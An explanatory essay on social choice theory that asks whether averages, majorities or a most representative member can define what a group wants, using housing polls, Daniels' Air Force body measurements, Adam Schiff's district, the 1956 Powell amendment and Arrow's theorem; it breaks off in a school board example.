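# Can the Average of a Group's Views Define What the Group Wants?

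## What it could mean for a group to want something

People often attribute beliefs and wishes to groups. Journalists report what the electorate prefers, lawyers argue over what a jury believed, and traders talk about what the markets expect. Two fields study such statements. Social choice theory examines the procedures that combine individual votes, preferences or judgments into a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Philosophers of collective attitudes ask the prior question of what makes a sentence about a group's beliefs or wishes true.

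The question "What do young people want from housing policy?" can be read in several ways. It can be a question about their priorities. MortgagePoint's *Survey* (2026) reports that in a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered American voters in July 2026, those aged 18 to 34 ranked the cost of housing above every other issue. This ranking doesn't show which policies they want, since two voters who both put housing first can disagree about whether to introduce rent control or loosen planning rules.

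Wanting something could also mean favoring particular remedies. Young people and renters in Australia want rent caps, public housing, grants for first-time buyers and rent assistance, according to Macquarie University's *Locked out* (2025), which announced a study of voters in that year's federal election. The announcement doesn't give the share of young people who support any of these remedies, but it does give figures for what they see as the causes of the housing crisis. They most often blamed high interest rates (43 percent), followed by low wage growth (37), immigration (32) and the supply of new housing (27). The statement "Young Australians blame interest rates" therefore describes only a minority of them. The sample was also modest, with a little over 1,000 voters of all ages answering the housing questions, according to Open Forum's *Fixing Australia's housing crisis*.

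The question might instead be about trade-offs, because people who like four policies may have to choose one. In *The Housing Belief Map* (2026), a report on British opinion by the polling firm Focaldata, 61 percent of renters wanted the government to make renting more affordable and secure now, and 31 percent preferred help buying a home later. The question could also be about what would be good for the young, whatever they tell pollsters.

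The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, argues that sentences about what a group believes are ambiguous even when everyone agrees that they summarize members' views. It may be unclear whose views count. "Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about the Russian population of 1916, whereas "Russia believed Germany's demands would be mild", said of the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk in 1917, is about a few diplomats. It may also be unclear how many members must agree. If 62,820,011 Russians had thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 had thought him good, Pettigrew would hesitate to say that Russia thought him evil. He thinks people should avoid such sentences wherever a misunderstanding is likely, and that this wouldn't make anything harder to express, because a sentence that listeners misread already fails to express what the speaker means.

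### Five candidate answers

A *profile* is a list of every member's views or rankings on the questions at hand. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one answer for the group.

Suppose three renters in their twenties rate three policies from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counts as support.

| | Rent cap | Grants for buyers | Denser building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 10 | 7 |
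| Ben | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Chloe | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Mean score | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Members in support | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The *average member* is an imagined person who has the group's mean value on every question. Here that person opposes the rent cap and supports the other two policies. The *majority profile* combines the majority's answers to each question taken separately. It includes the cap and denser building but not the grants. The two summaries disagree on two policies because the mean reflects how strongly members feel, while the majority depends only on how many are on each side. Chloe's zero is enough to turn the mean against the cap, and Ana's ten is enough to turn it in favor of the grants.

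The *common core* consists of the views that all, or nearly all, members share. In the table, it contains only denser building. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List uses a stricter concept, the common attitude, which every member holds, every member believes that every other member holds, and so on. Even a view that every member holds can fail this extra condition, because people misjudge what others in their group think. List cites a survey finding that in 1968 most white American adults grossly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

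The table has no bearing on the *ideal member*, an imagined person who perfectly embodies what membership of the group is supposed to mean. Describing the ideal Catholic requires an account of what being a Catholic involves, which the Church supplies. Being twenty-five comes with no such account, so anyone who describes the ideal young person has to get one from elsewhere.

The last candidate is the decision of an *organized group*, meaning the result of the procedure the group has agreed to use. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the committee of a tenants' union, they could vote, and the result would be the union's policy.

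### Groups with and without a procedure

An organized group, such as a court or company, has an agreed way of making decisions. Members of an unorganized group share a trait or position but have no such method. Women, young people and left-handed people are unorganized groups, although some of their members may start organizations.

For unorganized groups, List agrees with the philosopher Anthony Quinton that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. "Teenagers like Facebook" can only be a claim about individual teenagers. List does not think this holds for the US Supreme Court, whose position need not match what its judges individually think on each point. He thinks only groups that count as agents, with goals and a capacity to act on them, can have attitudes that are not just their members' attitudes described indirectly. Pettigrew requires less.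 In his example, every member of a jury has seen conclusive evidence of guilt, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible, and without it they would all think the defendant innocent. They set it aside as instructed and acquit. Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say that the jury believes the defendant innocent, although no juror does, because the rules for juries determine what a jury believes.

This difference changes where one looks for an answer. An observer can consult a jury's verdict, but for the young there is only a profile of their views and whatever rule the observer chooses to apply to it.

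A group that forms its views by a procedure can still be criticized. Pettigrew discusses a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which the executives of a tobacco company all know that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens but jointly adopt the opposite as the company's view. Lackey argues that the company would be lying if it announced that view. Pettigrew replies that a company could set up its rules so that, in one sense, it did hold the convenient belief, but that it would still be liable for designing them so badly.

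### Four tests

A summary that stands for a group should, first of all, not contradict itself. Majority views can fail this requirement, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a majority cycle. List cautions that the people in an opinion poll are not a single agent, so it is unsurprising if their combined answers are inconsistent. That inconsistency does not make the poll a bad one, but it becomes a defect once somebody has to act on the result.

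A summary should also not go against what every member wants. If all young people prefer a rent cap to a grant, a summary on which "the young" prefer the grant misrepresents them. This is the *unanimity condition*, which economists call the Pareto condition. It is a weak condition, since it doesn't apply if even one member disagrees.

Next, some real member could hold the answer, even if none does. Nobody in the table combines the average member's three positions, but a person easily could. By contrast, in a country where four in ten young people own a home, the average young person owns four tenths of a home, and no one forms a view of rent caps from that position.

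Finally, the answer should not depend on an arbitrary choice of rule. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles, and a rule has to assign one of three outcomes to each (the first option, the second, or a tie). That makes 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules, and for *n* voters the number is 3 to the power 2ⁿ. Most of these rules are absurd, and for a choice between two options there is a principled way to pick one. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule meets four conditions: it gives an outcome for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds.

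With more options, reasonable rules part company. Pettigrew imagines a hiring committee of three who rank four candidates from first to fourth:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bethany | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Caleb | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dragan | 4 | 2 | 2 |

After a discussion the three agree to put Caleb forward as the best candidate, perhaps because he is the only one nobody ranked last. No member thinks he is the best. Under the *Borda count*, a rule that gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, Agnes wins with six points and Caleb finishes last with three. Each method has some merit. List concludes more generally that there is no fact about a group's aggregate view apart from a rule, and he cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that no "will of the people" exists independently of the voting procedure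 that generates it.

An organized group, unlike young people as a whole, has a partial answer to this because its members agreed on a rule beforehand. If the committee's statutes prescribe the Borda count, its official choice is Agnes, but Pettigrew is still unsure whether an informal agreement on Caleb would also count as the committee's belief.

### Rousseau's two wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau saw much of this difficulty in 1762. In *The Social Contract*, he distinguishes the will of all from the general will (see the chapter "Whether the General Will Is Fallible" in the Standard Ebooks edition). The will of all includes private interests and is "no more than a sum of particular wills", while the general will concerns only the common interest. Rousseau proposes to find the general will by removing "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" from the particular wills and keeping what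 is left.

*Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) gives the example of a community that needs a turnpike and has to decide who pays. Each citizen would most like to use the road for free but would also accept an equal share of the cost. If the assembly adds up private wishes, the first proposal that exempts most people will pass. Suppose instead that citizens propose their own exemptions one at a time. When Jones moves that she alone should pay nothing, everyone else votes no. All such proposals fail as long as nobody forms a coalition, and the equal share is the only option left that everybody can accept.

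The article adds that no real procedure could carry out this subtraction reliably, and that Rousseau's working solution is to have citizens judge whether a law fits the general will, rather than vote for what they would like. A citizen who loses the vote then learns that he was mistaken about the general will. People answering a housing poll instead report what they would like. Rousseau also required that citizens have adequate information and form their judgments independently of factions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* identifies a further condition, that citizens live in broadly similar circumstances. Where wealth, occupations and cultures differ widely, a person, such as a landlord or a tenant, cannot find the common interest by imagining how a law would affect his or her own life.

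Scholars still disagree about what Rousseau meant by the general will. Some read it as whatever the assembly decides under the right procedure, which makes it the decision of an organized group. Others read it as a common interest that exists apart from what any citizen actually wants, which is close to the will of an ideal member. His idea of cancelling out the pluses and minuses among individual wills looks like a search for a common core. Rousseau could move among these ideas more easily than a pollster can, because he was writing about citizens who meet and vote.

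### Describing, predicting and speaking for a group

How much a failed test matters depends on what the summary is for. One aim is to describe the members. Focaldata, for example, reports that 66 percent of the British public back a cap on rents. That still describes the public's view on rent caps even if the same people hold other views that fit badly with it.

Predicting what members will do is a different task. Focaldata showed half its respondents a short illustration comparing prices in a town that built new homes on time with prices in a town that delayed them. The illustration produced a rise of about 5 points in the belief that more homes would lower rents and prices, but no change in support for new homes in the respondents' own area. A campaigner who had tracked only that belief would have wrongly expected people to welcome new homes nearby.

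Even a unanimous view can be a poor basis for prediction. In another of Pettigrew's examples, all the scientists in a field accept the same theory, but for different reasons. Half value simplicity most and think the theory is simpler than its rival. The other half value explanation most and think the theory is more complicated than its rival but explains more. "The field accepts the theory" is accurate, and it is enough to predict which textbooks the field will use. But if new evidence showed that the theory was simpler than anyone thought and explained less, half the field would have more reason to accept it and the other half would have less. Nobody could have predicted this split just from knowing that everyone accepted the theory.

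Speaking for a group requires authority, and describing its members' views accurately is not enough to give someone that authority. The jury's acquittal speaks for the jury even though it describes no member's private belief. A statement can also describe a group accurately without speaking for it. Pettigrew supposes that most LGBT+ people in some place consider marriage equality a priority, so that a sentence to that effect about "the LGBT+ community" is true as a summary. Listeners may take the word "community" to imply an organization with a procedure and spokespeople, and there are always people willing to act as those spokespeople. They may be right about the group's view of marriage, but when they move on to another subject, the audience may wrongly go on treating their opinions as the group's. Pettigrew takes the point from the political scientist Adolph Reed Jr., who in the 1990s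 asked who "the Black community" was and how anyone could check the claims of those who said they represented it.

Housing is a similar case. Deloitte Access Economics' *Australia's Youth Agenda* (2025) notes that people under 40 hold only 7.6 percent of the seats in the federal parliament, which is a fair reason for somebody to advocate for them. But its subtitle, "Fewer handouts, more homes", seems at odds with the grants and rent assistance on Macquarie University's list. Either document may contain good advice, but young Australians have no shared procedure for adopting one and rejecting the other.

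## Air Force measurements and a congressional district: when nobody matches the average

Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer and statistician, made the average member of a group a subject of science. He wanted to found a "social physics" that would count, measure and predict human actions, and, as *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016) explains, he put a statistical composite, the average man, at the center of it. In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, first published in Paris in 1835, he wrote that the average man is "in a nation what the centre of gravity is in a body" (quoted in Today in Science History).

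Hankins (1908), in a dissertation on Quetelet, counts the idea of the average man as a type among Quetelet's most important statistical principles. Quetelet thought that someone with all the average qualities of his time would represent everything great, good and beautiful in it, so the average member of a group would also be its ideal member. This idea comes naturally to an astronomer, because repeated observations of a star scatter around its true position and averaging them cancels most of the errors. But the differences between Belgians are not errors in copying one true Belgian. The comparison with a center of gravity also has a weakness, because an object's center of gravity can lie outside its material, as it does in a ring.

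### Ten measurements of 4,063 men

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, searched the records of a body survey of 4,063 flying personnel for average men. He picked ten of the survey's more than 130 measurements and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about three tenths of a standard deviation of the mean. (The standard deviation is a common measure of how widely values spread around their mean.) The mean height was 175.5 cm and the standard deviation 6.2 cm, so after some rounding, any man between 173.95 and 177.95 cm counted as average in height. Daniels defended the width of these ranges by arguing that most of them span at least a full clothing size.

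He then removed every man who wasn't average in height, then every remaining man who wasn't average in chest circumference, and so on through the list. The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the ten measurements had been unrelated.

| Measurement | Men average on this one | Men still remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
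| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

The expected figures come from multiplying the shares of men who were average in each measurement. About 26 percent were average in height and 25 percent in chest circumference. If the two were unrelated, 26 percent of 25 percent, or about 6.5 percent, would be average in both. Multiplying all ten shares this way gives roughly one man in 350,000, or 0.01 men in a sample of 4,063.

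Body measurements are correlated, so a man of average height is more likely than others to have arms of average length. Among the 302 men who had passed the first two steps, 47 percent also had average sleeve length, compared with 31 percent of the whole sample. This correlation slowed the elimination considerably. Two men were left after nine steps, whereas unrelated measurements would have left an expected 0.05. The correlations were still far from perfect, since perfect ones would have left about a quarter of the men average in everything.

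The final zero is partly luck, since one of the last two men could easily have had an average crotch length too. It also depends on how wide a range counts as average. But the range would have to be very wide for half of all men to be average on all ten measurements. If the measurements were unrelated, each range would have to include 93 percent of men, and "average height" would run from about 164 to 187 cm.

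Daniels also checked 100 more measurements of one of the two men who remained after nine steps. Of these, 62 fell in the middle 40 percent of the population, 29 were below that range and 9 were above it. An ordinary man would have about 40 in that range. Still, being average in nine respects was a poor guide to the rest of this man's body.

Daniels chose the ten measurements because they were useful for designing clothing, though popular retellings often describe his study as being about cockpits. He added that measurements for cockpit layout or seats would have given much the same result, so the lesson of the popular story is still roughly right.

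Seventy years later, *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated the procedure on two newer databases, one military (ANSUR II) and one civilian (CAESAR), with a slightly different calculation of the middle range. This time a few people passed all ten tests. The most in any sample was three, all men, in the sample that pooled the men and women of ANSUR II. No women in that sample remained after the sixth measurement. A pooled average can match almost nobody and still fit one part of the group worse than another.

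### Five voters in Adam Schiff's district

Opinions also vary in many respects, but political scientists often place voters and politicians on a single scale from liberal to conservative and measure the distance between them. Most American voters fall near the middle of such scales and most members of Congress fall well away from it, so many scholars conclude that Congress represents the public badly.

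Ahler and Broockman argue in *The Delegate Paradox* (2018) that this doesn't follow. Their first example is the California district that Adam Schiff, a Democrat, represented in 2009. A national survey that year asked people how they would have voted on five bills before Congress. The table shows the answers of the five respondents at the middle of the district's left-right range, with L for the liberal answer and C for the conservative one.

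| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay (Ledbetter Act) | L | L | C | L | L | L |
| Children's health insurance | L | L | L | L | C | L |
| Economic stimulus | L | C | L | C | L | L |
| Clean Energy Act | C | L | L | C | L | L |
| Obamacare | L | L | L | L | C | L |
| Liberal answers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Agreement with all 25 answers | 68% | 68% | 60% | 64% | 48% | 72% |

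The majority profile is liberal on all five bills, although none of the five voters is. Schiff voted for all five, so he looks more extreme on a left-right scale than any of these constituents. Yet his votes match 18 of their 25 answers, and no other voting record could match more.

Ahler and Broockman compare Schiff with an imaginary moderate who opposes the stimulus and supports the other four bills. They report that this moderate agrees with the voters 64 percent of the time, but the votes they list, which are identical to Voter 2's, match 17 of the 25 answers, or 68 percent. The moderate still does worse than Schiff because the two differ only on the stimulus, which three of the five voters wanted.

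The example shows that two measures of representation can favor different politicians. *Ideological distance* gives each person a score, here the share of liberal positions, and compares the politician's score with the constituents' mean score. The constituents average 0.72, so Schiff, at 1, is 0.28 away, and the moderate, at 0.8, is 0.08 away. *Issue agreement* is the chance that a randomly chosen constituent agrees with the politician on a randomly chosen bill. Schiff scores higher on this measure, with 0.72 to the moderate's 0.68.

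Ideological distance and issue agreement conflict because they average the table in different directions. Ideological distance first averages down each column, so Voter 1 (against the energy bill) and Voter 2 (against the stimulus) both score 0.8, and the scores no longer show which bill each of them disliked. Issue agreement averages along the rows, bill by bill, so it keeps that information but loses the fact that every one of these people had at least one objection to the liberal program.

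### Beyond one district

Five voters from one district might be unusual, so Ahler and Broockman used six years of the same survey between 2008 and 2016, with about 240,000 responses, to estimate majority opinion in every House district on every bill the survey covered. They imagined a House in which each member always voted with the district's majority. This House would split into two camps on the usual scale, even though the median voter in most districts is close to the center. The actual House was even more divided, particularly on the Republican side.

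A polarized legislature therefore isn't in itself evidence of bad representation, but the existing members weren't necessarily good representatives. Democrats voted with their district's majority 69 percent of the time on average, and Republicans 52 percent, little better than chance. Members' distance from their districts on the left-right scale also didn't reliably predict which of them were out of step on the issues. Within each party in each year, the correlation between the two measures ranged from -0.23 to 0.75 and was usually weak.

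Ahler and Broockman tested whether voters care more about a representative's general outlook than about particular bills. In January 2014 they asked 1,240 Americans 27 yes-or-no policy questions. Two months later, 513 of them chose between pairs of imaginary politicians. In one experiment, each politician had random positions on four of the issues. People tended to pick the politician closer to them on the left-right scale, but only because that politician usually agreed with them on more issues. When both politicians agreed with them equally often, closeness on the scale made no systematic difference.

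Another experiment set the two measures against each other by asking respondents to choose between two politicians. One shared all four of the respondent's positions but scored as ideologically distant, and the other scored as ideologically close but disagreed on all four. Of 132 respondents, 66.9 percent chose the politician who agreed with them. Prompting other respondents to think about ideology, or showing them where both politicians stood on the scale, made no real difference. The choice was starker than voters usually face, however, since a real moderate would differ from a district on one or two bills out of five. Remarkably, a third of respondents preferred the politician who disagreed with them on every issue.

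Ahler and Broockman also offer a real example, Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries. A website that rates candidates placed him nearer the center than his rivals because he combined very conservative views on immigration with statements on taxes that were to the left of his party. In a survey of 933 Americans, conservative views on immigration strongly predicted support for him. Ahler and Broockman add that being moderate overall stopped predicting support once they took these views into account, but the estimated effect of moderation barely changed (from 0.05 to 0.06). It lost statistical significance because only a third of the sample had answered the immigration questions. The safer conclusion is that Trump's score on the scale placed him near people who shared few of his opinions.

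Another limitation of all this is that issue agreement counts every bill equally, even though a voter may care far more about Obamacare than about the other four bills combined. Ahler and Broockman acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

### Are the voters in the middle moderate?

The paradox depends on voters whose opinions are a real mixture, strongly liberal on some subjects and strongly conservative on others. But a voter who is in the middle on everything can also give a mix of liberal and conservative answers to a survey. He opposes raising the minimum wage to $20, which counts as a conservative answer, and he also opposes cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one.

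The example is from Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, who think that many voters are like the second person. They built a statistical model that sorts respondents into three types by the pattern of their answers:

- People whose views fit a single left-right scale. The chance that person *i* says yes to question *j* is Λ(β<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>)). Here x<sub>i</sub> is the person's place on the scale, α<sub>j</sub> is the point at which the question divides people, β<sub>j</sub> is how sharply it divides them, and Λ is a function that turns any number into a probability.
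- People with genuine views that don't fit the scale. Each of them says yes to question *j* with the same probability, λ<sub>j</sub>.
- Inattentive people, who say yes to everything with probability one half.

Across 285,485 respondents, Fowler and colleagues estimated the three shares at 72.8, 20.7 and 6.5 percent. Many in the largest group had scores near the middle. The researchers checked the model using a survey in which respondents were asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15. The people the model had placed in the middle of the scale were the most likely to reject both.

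If this is right, it affects who can represent a district. If everyone's views fit one scale perfectly, we could line the voters up from most liberal to most conservative, and each bill would divide the line at some point, with supporters on one side and opponents on the other. The voter in the middle would always be on the larger side, so at least one real person would hold the majority profile. The voters in the table from Schiff's district can't be lined up this way. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each gave one conservative answer, but on three different bills, and on a perfect scale it would have been the same bill.

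Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, found a flaw in the sorting. The first type can include people at any point along a line, but the second allows only one set of views, because λ<sub>j</sub> is the same for everyone in it. If the second type fits people who are liberal on social questions and conservative on economic ones, it can't also fit people with the reverse combination, so the model tends to place those people on the left-right line, near its middle.

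To see how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 respondents whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated, and 10,000 whose views had some or complete left-right consistency. The model wrongly assigned 75 percent of the first group to the left-right scale. It labeled 44 percent of them moderates, compared with 18 percent of the simulated people whose views were one-dimensional. Broockman and Lauderdale also cite an earlier survey by Broockman in which, on a typical issue, only 18 percent of voters supported a policy between the two parties' positions.

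The 72.8 percent is therefore not a usable count of Americans whose opinions fit one scale. The reply does not undermine the minimum-wage check, however, which is reasonable evidence that some people really are in the middle on that issue. Finding out how many would require surveys that offer several options on each issue and ask the same people the same questions more than once, as Broockman and Lauderdale recommend. Such surveys are uncommon. In the Niskanen Center interview *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Anthony Fowler says that pollsters usually try to write questions that split the public about evenly, although lopsided questions would better separate moderates from people with more extreme views.

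More recent work points toward mixture but doesn't prove it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party in their own words, and used a language model to sort the descriptions. *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* (Morris, 2026) reports that 8 percent of people who call themselves moderate described a moderate party. The rest wanted a left-wing or right-wing party, or talked mainly about the cost of living or a broken political system. This is good evidence that self-described moderates don't share a program. It is weaker evidence about their views on single issues, since someone who favors a middling minimum wage is unlikely to name that as the purpose of a party.

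Broockman and another political scientist, Joshua Kalla, tested what candidates gain by moving toward the middle. In *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?* (2026), 6,000 people judged presidential candidates with randomly varied positions. Moving toward the other party won votes on issues where the candidate's own party held an unpopular position, but gained nothing or lost votes on issues where the majority already agreed with the party. Morris reports that the average gain was only one or two percentage points. We would expect both results if voters judge policies one by one, as Ahler and Broockman think they do.

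### Picking the most representative member

The majority profile of Schiff's five voters is a small case of what voting theorists call a multiple-election paradox, in which the winning combination is one that no voter supports. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, give a larger one, with 41 people voting on three proposals:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
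|---|---|---|---|
| 20 voters | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 voters | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11 voters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three proposals pass, although every voter opposed one of them. This may be harmless, because each voter gets their way on two of the three, but it is a problem if there is only money for two.

Endriss and Grandi suggest choosing a real voter's ballot as the group's answer. Their *average-voter rule* picks the ballot with the fewest total disagreements with everyone else's. Here it picks No, Yes, Yes. The other 21 voters each disagree with that ballot on two proposals, which makes 42 disagreements, one more than the majority profile's 41. But 20 people want this combination, and the budget allows it. The result is also always as coherent as a real person's ballot, whereas majority views can logically contradict each other.

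Endriss and Grandi prove that the ballot the rule chooses always has fewer than twice as many disagreements as the best possible combination, B, unless B has none. The main idea is that the number of questions on which two voters differ is at most the number on which the first differs from B plus the number on which the second does. Averaged over all pairs of voters, this means that members' ballots have, on average, at most twice as many disagreements as B. The most representative member's ballot has no more than that average.

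In Schiff's district the rule selects either Voter 1 or Voter 2, with eight disagreements each against seven for the majority profile. The loss is small, but the tie is awkward because Voter 1 would pass the stimulus and reject the energy bill, while Voter 2 would do the opposite. Ties can be much worse. Endriss and Grandi describe 23 people voting on five issues. Ten say yes to issues 2 and 3 only, and ten say yes to issues 4 and 5 only. Of the other three, two say yes to issue 1 only, and one says yes to everything except issue 1. Under the average-voter rule, the two groups of ten tie at 48 disagreements each. They differ on four of the five issues, so whoever breaks the tie decides those four.

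A second version, the *majority-voter rule*, picks the ballot closest to the majority profile and is faster to compute. In the same example, the majority says no to all five issues, and the closest ballots belong to two outliers who want only issue 1, which all 21 other voters oppose. The pair's ballot has 65 disagreements.

The guarantee is weakest when each member wants something different. Suppose five residents each want the town to fund a single project, and each picks a different one. The majority profile funds nothing, which produces five disagreements in total. Adopting any one resident's ballot funds only that resident's project and produces eight. Neither result shows that all five residents want the town to build something.

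A member who is representative on the questions in a survey may not be representative on the next question, which is the difficulty Daniels ran into with his last two men. The average-voter rule is a sensible way to settle a fixed list of issues, particularly when some combinations are impossible, but it gives no reason to consult Voter 1 about a sixth bill.

### Where averages work

Most of these difficulties come from combining many questions. They shrink when there is only one question and its answer is a quantity. In the Niskanen Center interview, Fowler imagines a survey that asks about raising the minimum wage to $9, then $10, then $11 and so on. Anyone who would accept $15 would presumably accept $14, so a single number can sum up each person's answers.

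Suppose five people want minimum wages of $8, $10, $12, $15 and $20, and each prefers figures closer to their own. The median, $12, would win a majority vote against any other figure, because the three people who want $12 or more would vote against anything lower, and the three who want $12 or less would vote against anything higher. It is also a figure that someone in the group wants. The mean is $13, which would lose to $12 by three votes to two. If the person who wants $20 asked for $40 instead, the mean would rise to $17, while the median would stay at $12.

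This is the reasoning behind the median voter theorem, which predicts that two competing candidates will both move to the middle. A Hoover Institution essay names two assumptions behind the prediction: voters' views form a bell curve along a single axis, and everyone votes for the nearest candidate. The prediction requires the single axis, though not strictly the bell curve. If there is a second question, such as how large a rent subsidy should be, the median answers to the two questions may belong to different people.

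The mean is the better summary when only a total matters. A quartermaster buying cloth for 4,063 uniforms can multiply the mean amount per man by 4,063, as long as the tailors cut each uniform to size.

Even for a single quantity, the middle can be the wrong choice if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Daniels gives the example of a doorway. The average man in his sample was about 5 feet 9 inches tall, and a door of that height would make roughly half the Air Force stoop. A door of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95 percent of the men walk through upright, with no disadvantage to shorter men.

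## A House vote on school aid: when majorities contradict each other

In the summer of 1956 the US House of Representatives had to decide in one bill whether the federal government should help build schools and whether states with segregated schools should get any of the money. The bill would have spent $1.6 billion on 300,000 classrooms over four years, according to *Time* magazine. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that failed to comply with Supreme Court decisions. The Court had ruled school segregation unconstitutional two years earlier in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

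Powell argued that federal money for segregated schools would help southern districts get around the ruling, and that the new buildings would be in the wrong places once desegregation came. *The Powell Amendment*, a Harvard Crimson article from that March, predicted that he would probably kill the bill, since southern senators were certain to block it if his amendment was attached.

The bill never reached the Senate. On July 5 the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*. It then rejected the amended bill by 224 votes to 194, according to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*. The House had 435 members, so at least 14 of them must have voted for the amendment and then against the amended bill.

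Several political scientists think the bill would have passed without the amendment. If they are right, most of the House preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one.

### How three consistent people make an inconsistent group

Finocchiaro and Jenkins use three imaginary legislators to explain how this can happen. The labels below match the camps that *Time* described: a Democratic Party split over race and conservative Republicans who opposed federal aid on principle.

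| | Southern Democrat | Northern Democrat | Opponent of federal aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Original bill | Amended bill | No bill |
| Second choice | No bill | Original bill | Amended bill |
| Last choice | Amended bill | No bill | Original bill |

Each legislator's ranking is consistent. The two Democrats prefer the original bill to no bill, the northern Democrat and the opponent of aid prefer the amended bill to the original, and the southern Democrat and the opponent of aid prefer no bill to the amended one. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785.

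The outcome then depends on the order of voting. The House votes on amendments first and on the bill last, so the amended bill beats the original and then loses to passing no bill. If the House first chose between the original bill and passing no bill, the original would win and then lose to the amended bill. If it first chose between the amended bill and passing no bill, the original would win in the final vote.

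The northern Democrat could have prevented the defeat and saved her second choice by voting against the amendment, even though she liked it. Political scientists call this sophisticated voting. A *killer amendment*, which turns a winning bill into a losing one, can succeed only if enough members refuse to vote this way. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest that members refuse when they can't explain the tactic to their constituents. For example, a representative who had campaigned against segregation would have had to explain a vote to fund segregated schools.

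### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and another aggregation rule would do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, proved that no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of modest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
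- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options from better to worse. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose preferences between options always become the group's, whatever the others think.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

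By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group has three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering.

The proof uses the same pattern of rankings as the table. Suppose that a rule meets the first three conditions and independence, and that it always gives the two Democrats their way when they agree. They both prefer the original bill to no bill, so the group does too. If the group ranks the amended bill above no bill, the northern Democrat has prevailed alone, since the other two prefer no bill. If it doesn't, it ranks no bill at least as high as the amended bill. Since it ranks the original bill above no bill, it must also rank the original above the amended bill. Only the southern Democrat prefers the original to the amended bill, so he has prevailed alone.

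A legislator who prevails alone on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the northern Democrat prevails on the amended bill against no bill. She ranks the amended bill first, no bill second and the original last, while the other two put no bill first and rank the two bills in either order. The group puts the amended bill above no bill, because she prevails on that pair, and no bill above the original, because everyone agrees. It must therefore put the amended bill above the original. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank those two bills, and the other two legislators could have ranked them either way. So she prevails on this pair as well, and similar steps give her every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

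For larger groups, the same reasoning applies to blocs of voters. The unanimity condition means that all the voters together always prevail when they agree. If we divide a bloc that always prevails into two parts, one of the parts must always prevail by itself. We can keep dividing the part that prevails until it contains only one person.

The economist James Buchanan objected to the condition that a group rank options consistently, since a group isn't a person. Arrow answered that consistency keeps the final choice from depending on the path taken to it, as it did with the three school options. A weaker form of consistency, which allows A to tie with B and B with C while A still beats C, is compatible with the other conditions. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule meeting this weaker set of conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they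 all agree and who can each veto any preference they oppose.

### One board, three winners

Independence is the most disputed of the conditions, and many familiar voting methods violate it. Suppose seven members of a school board rank five ways to spend a grant:

| | Three members | Two members | Two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Art room | Classrooms | Dining hall |
| 2nd | Books | Books | Classrooms |
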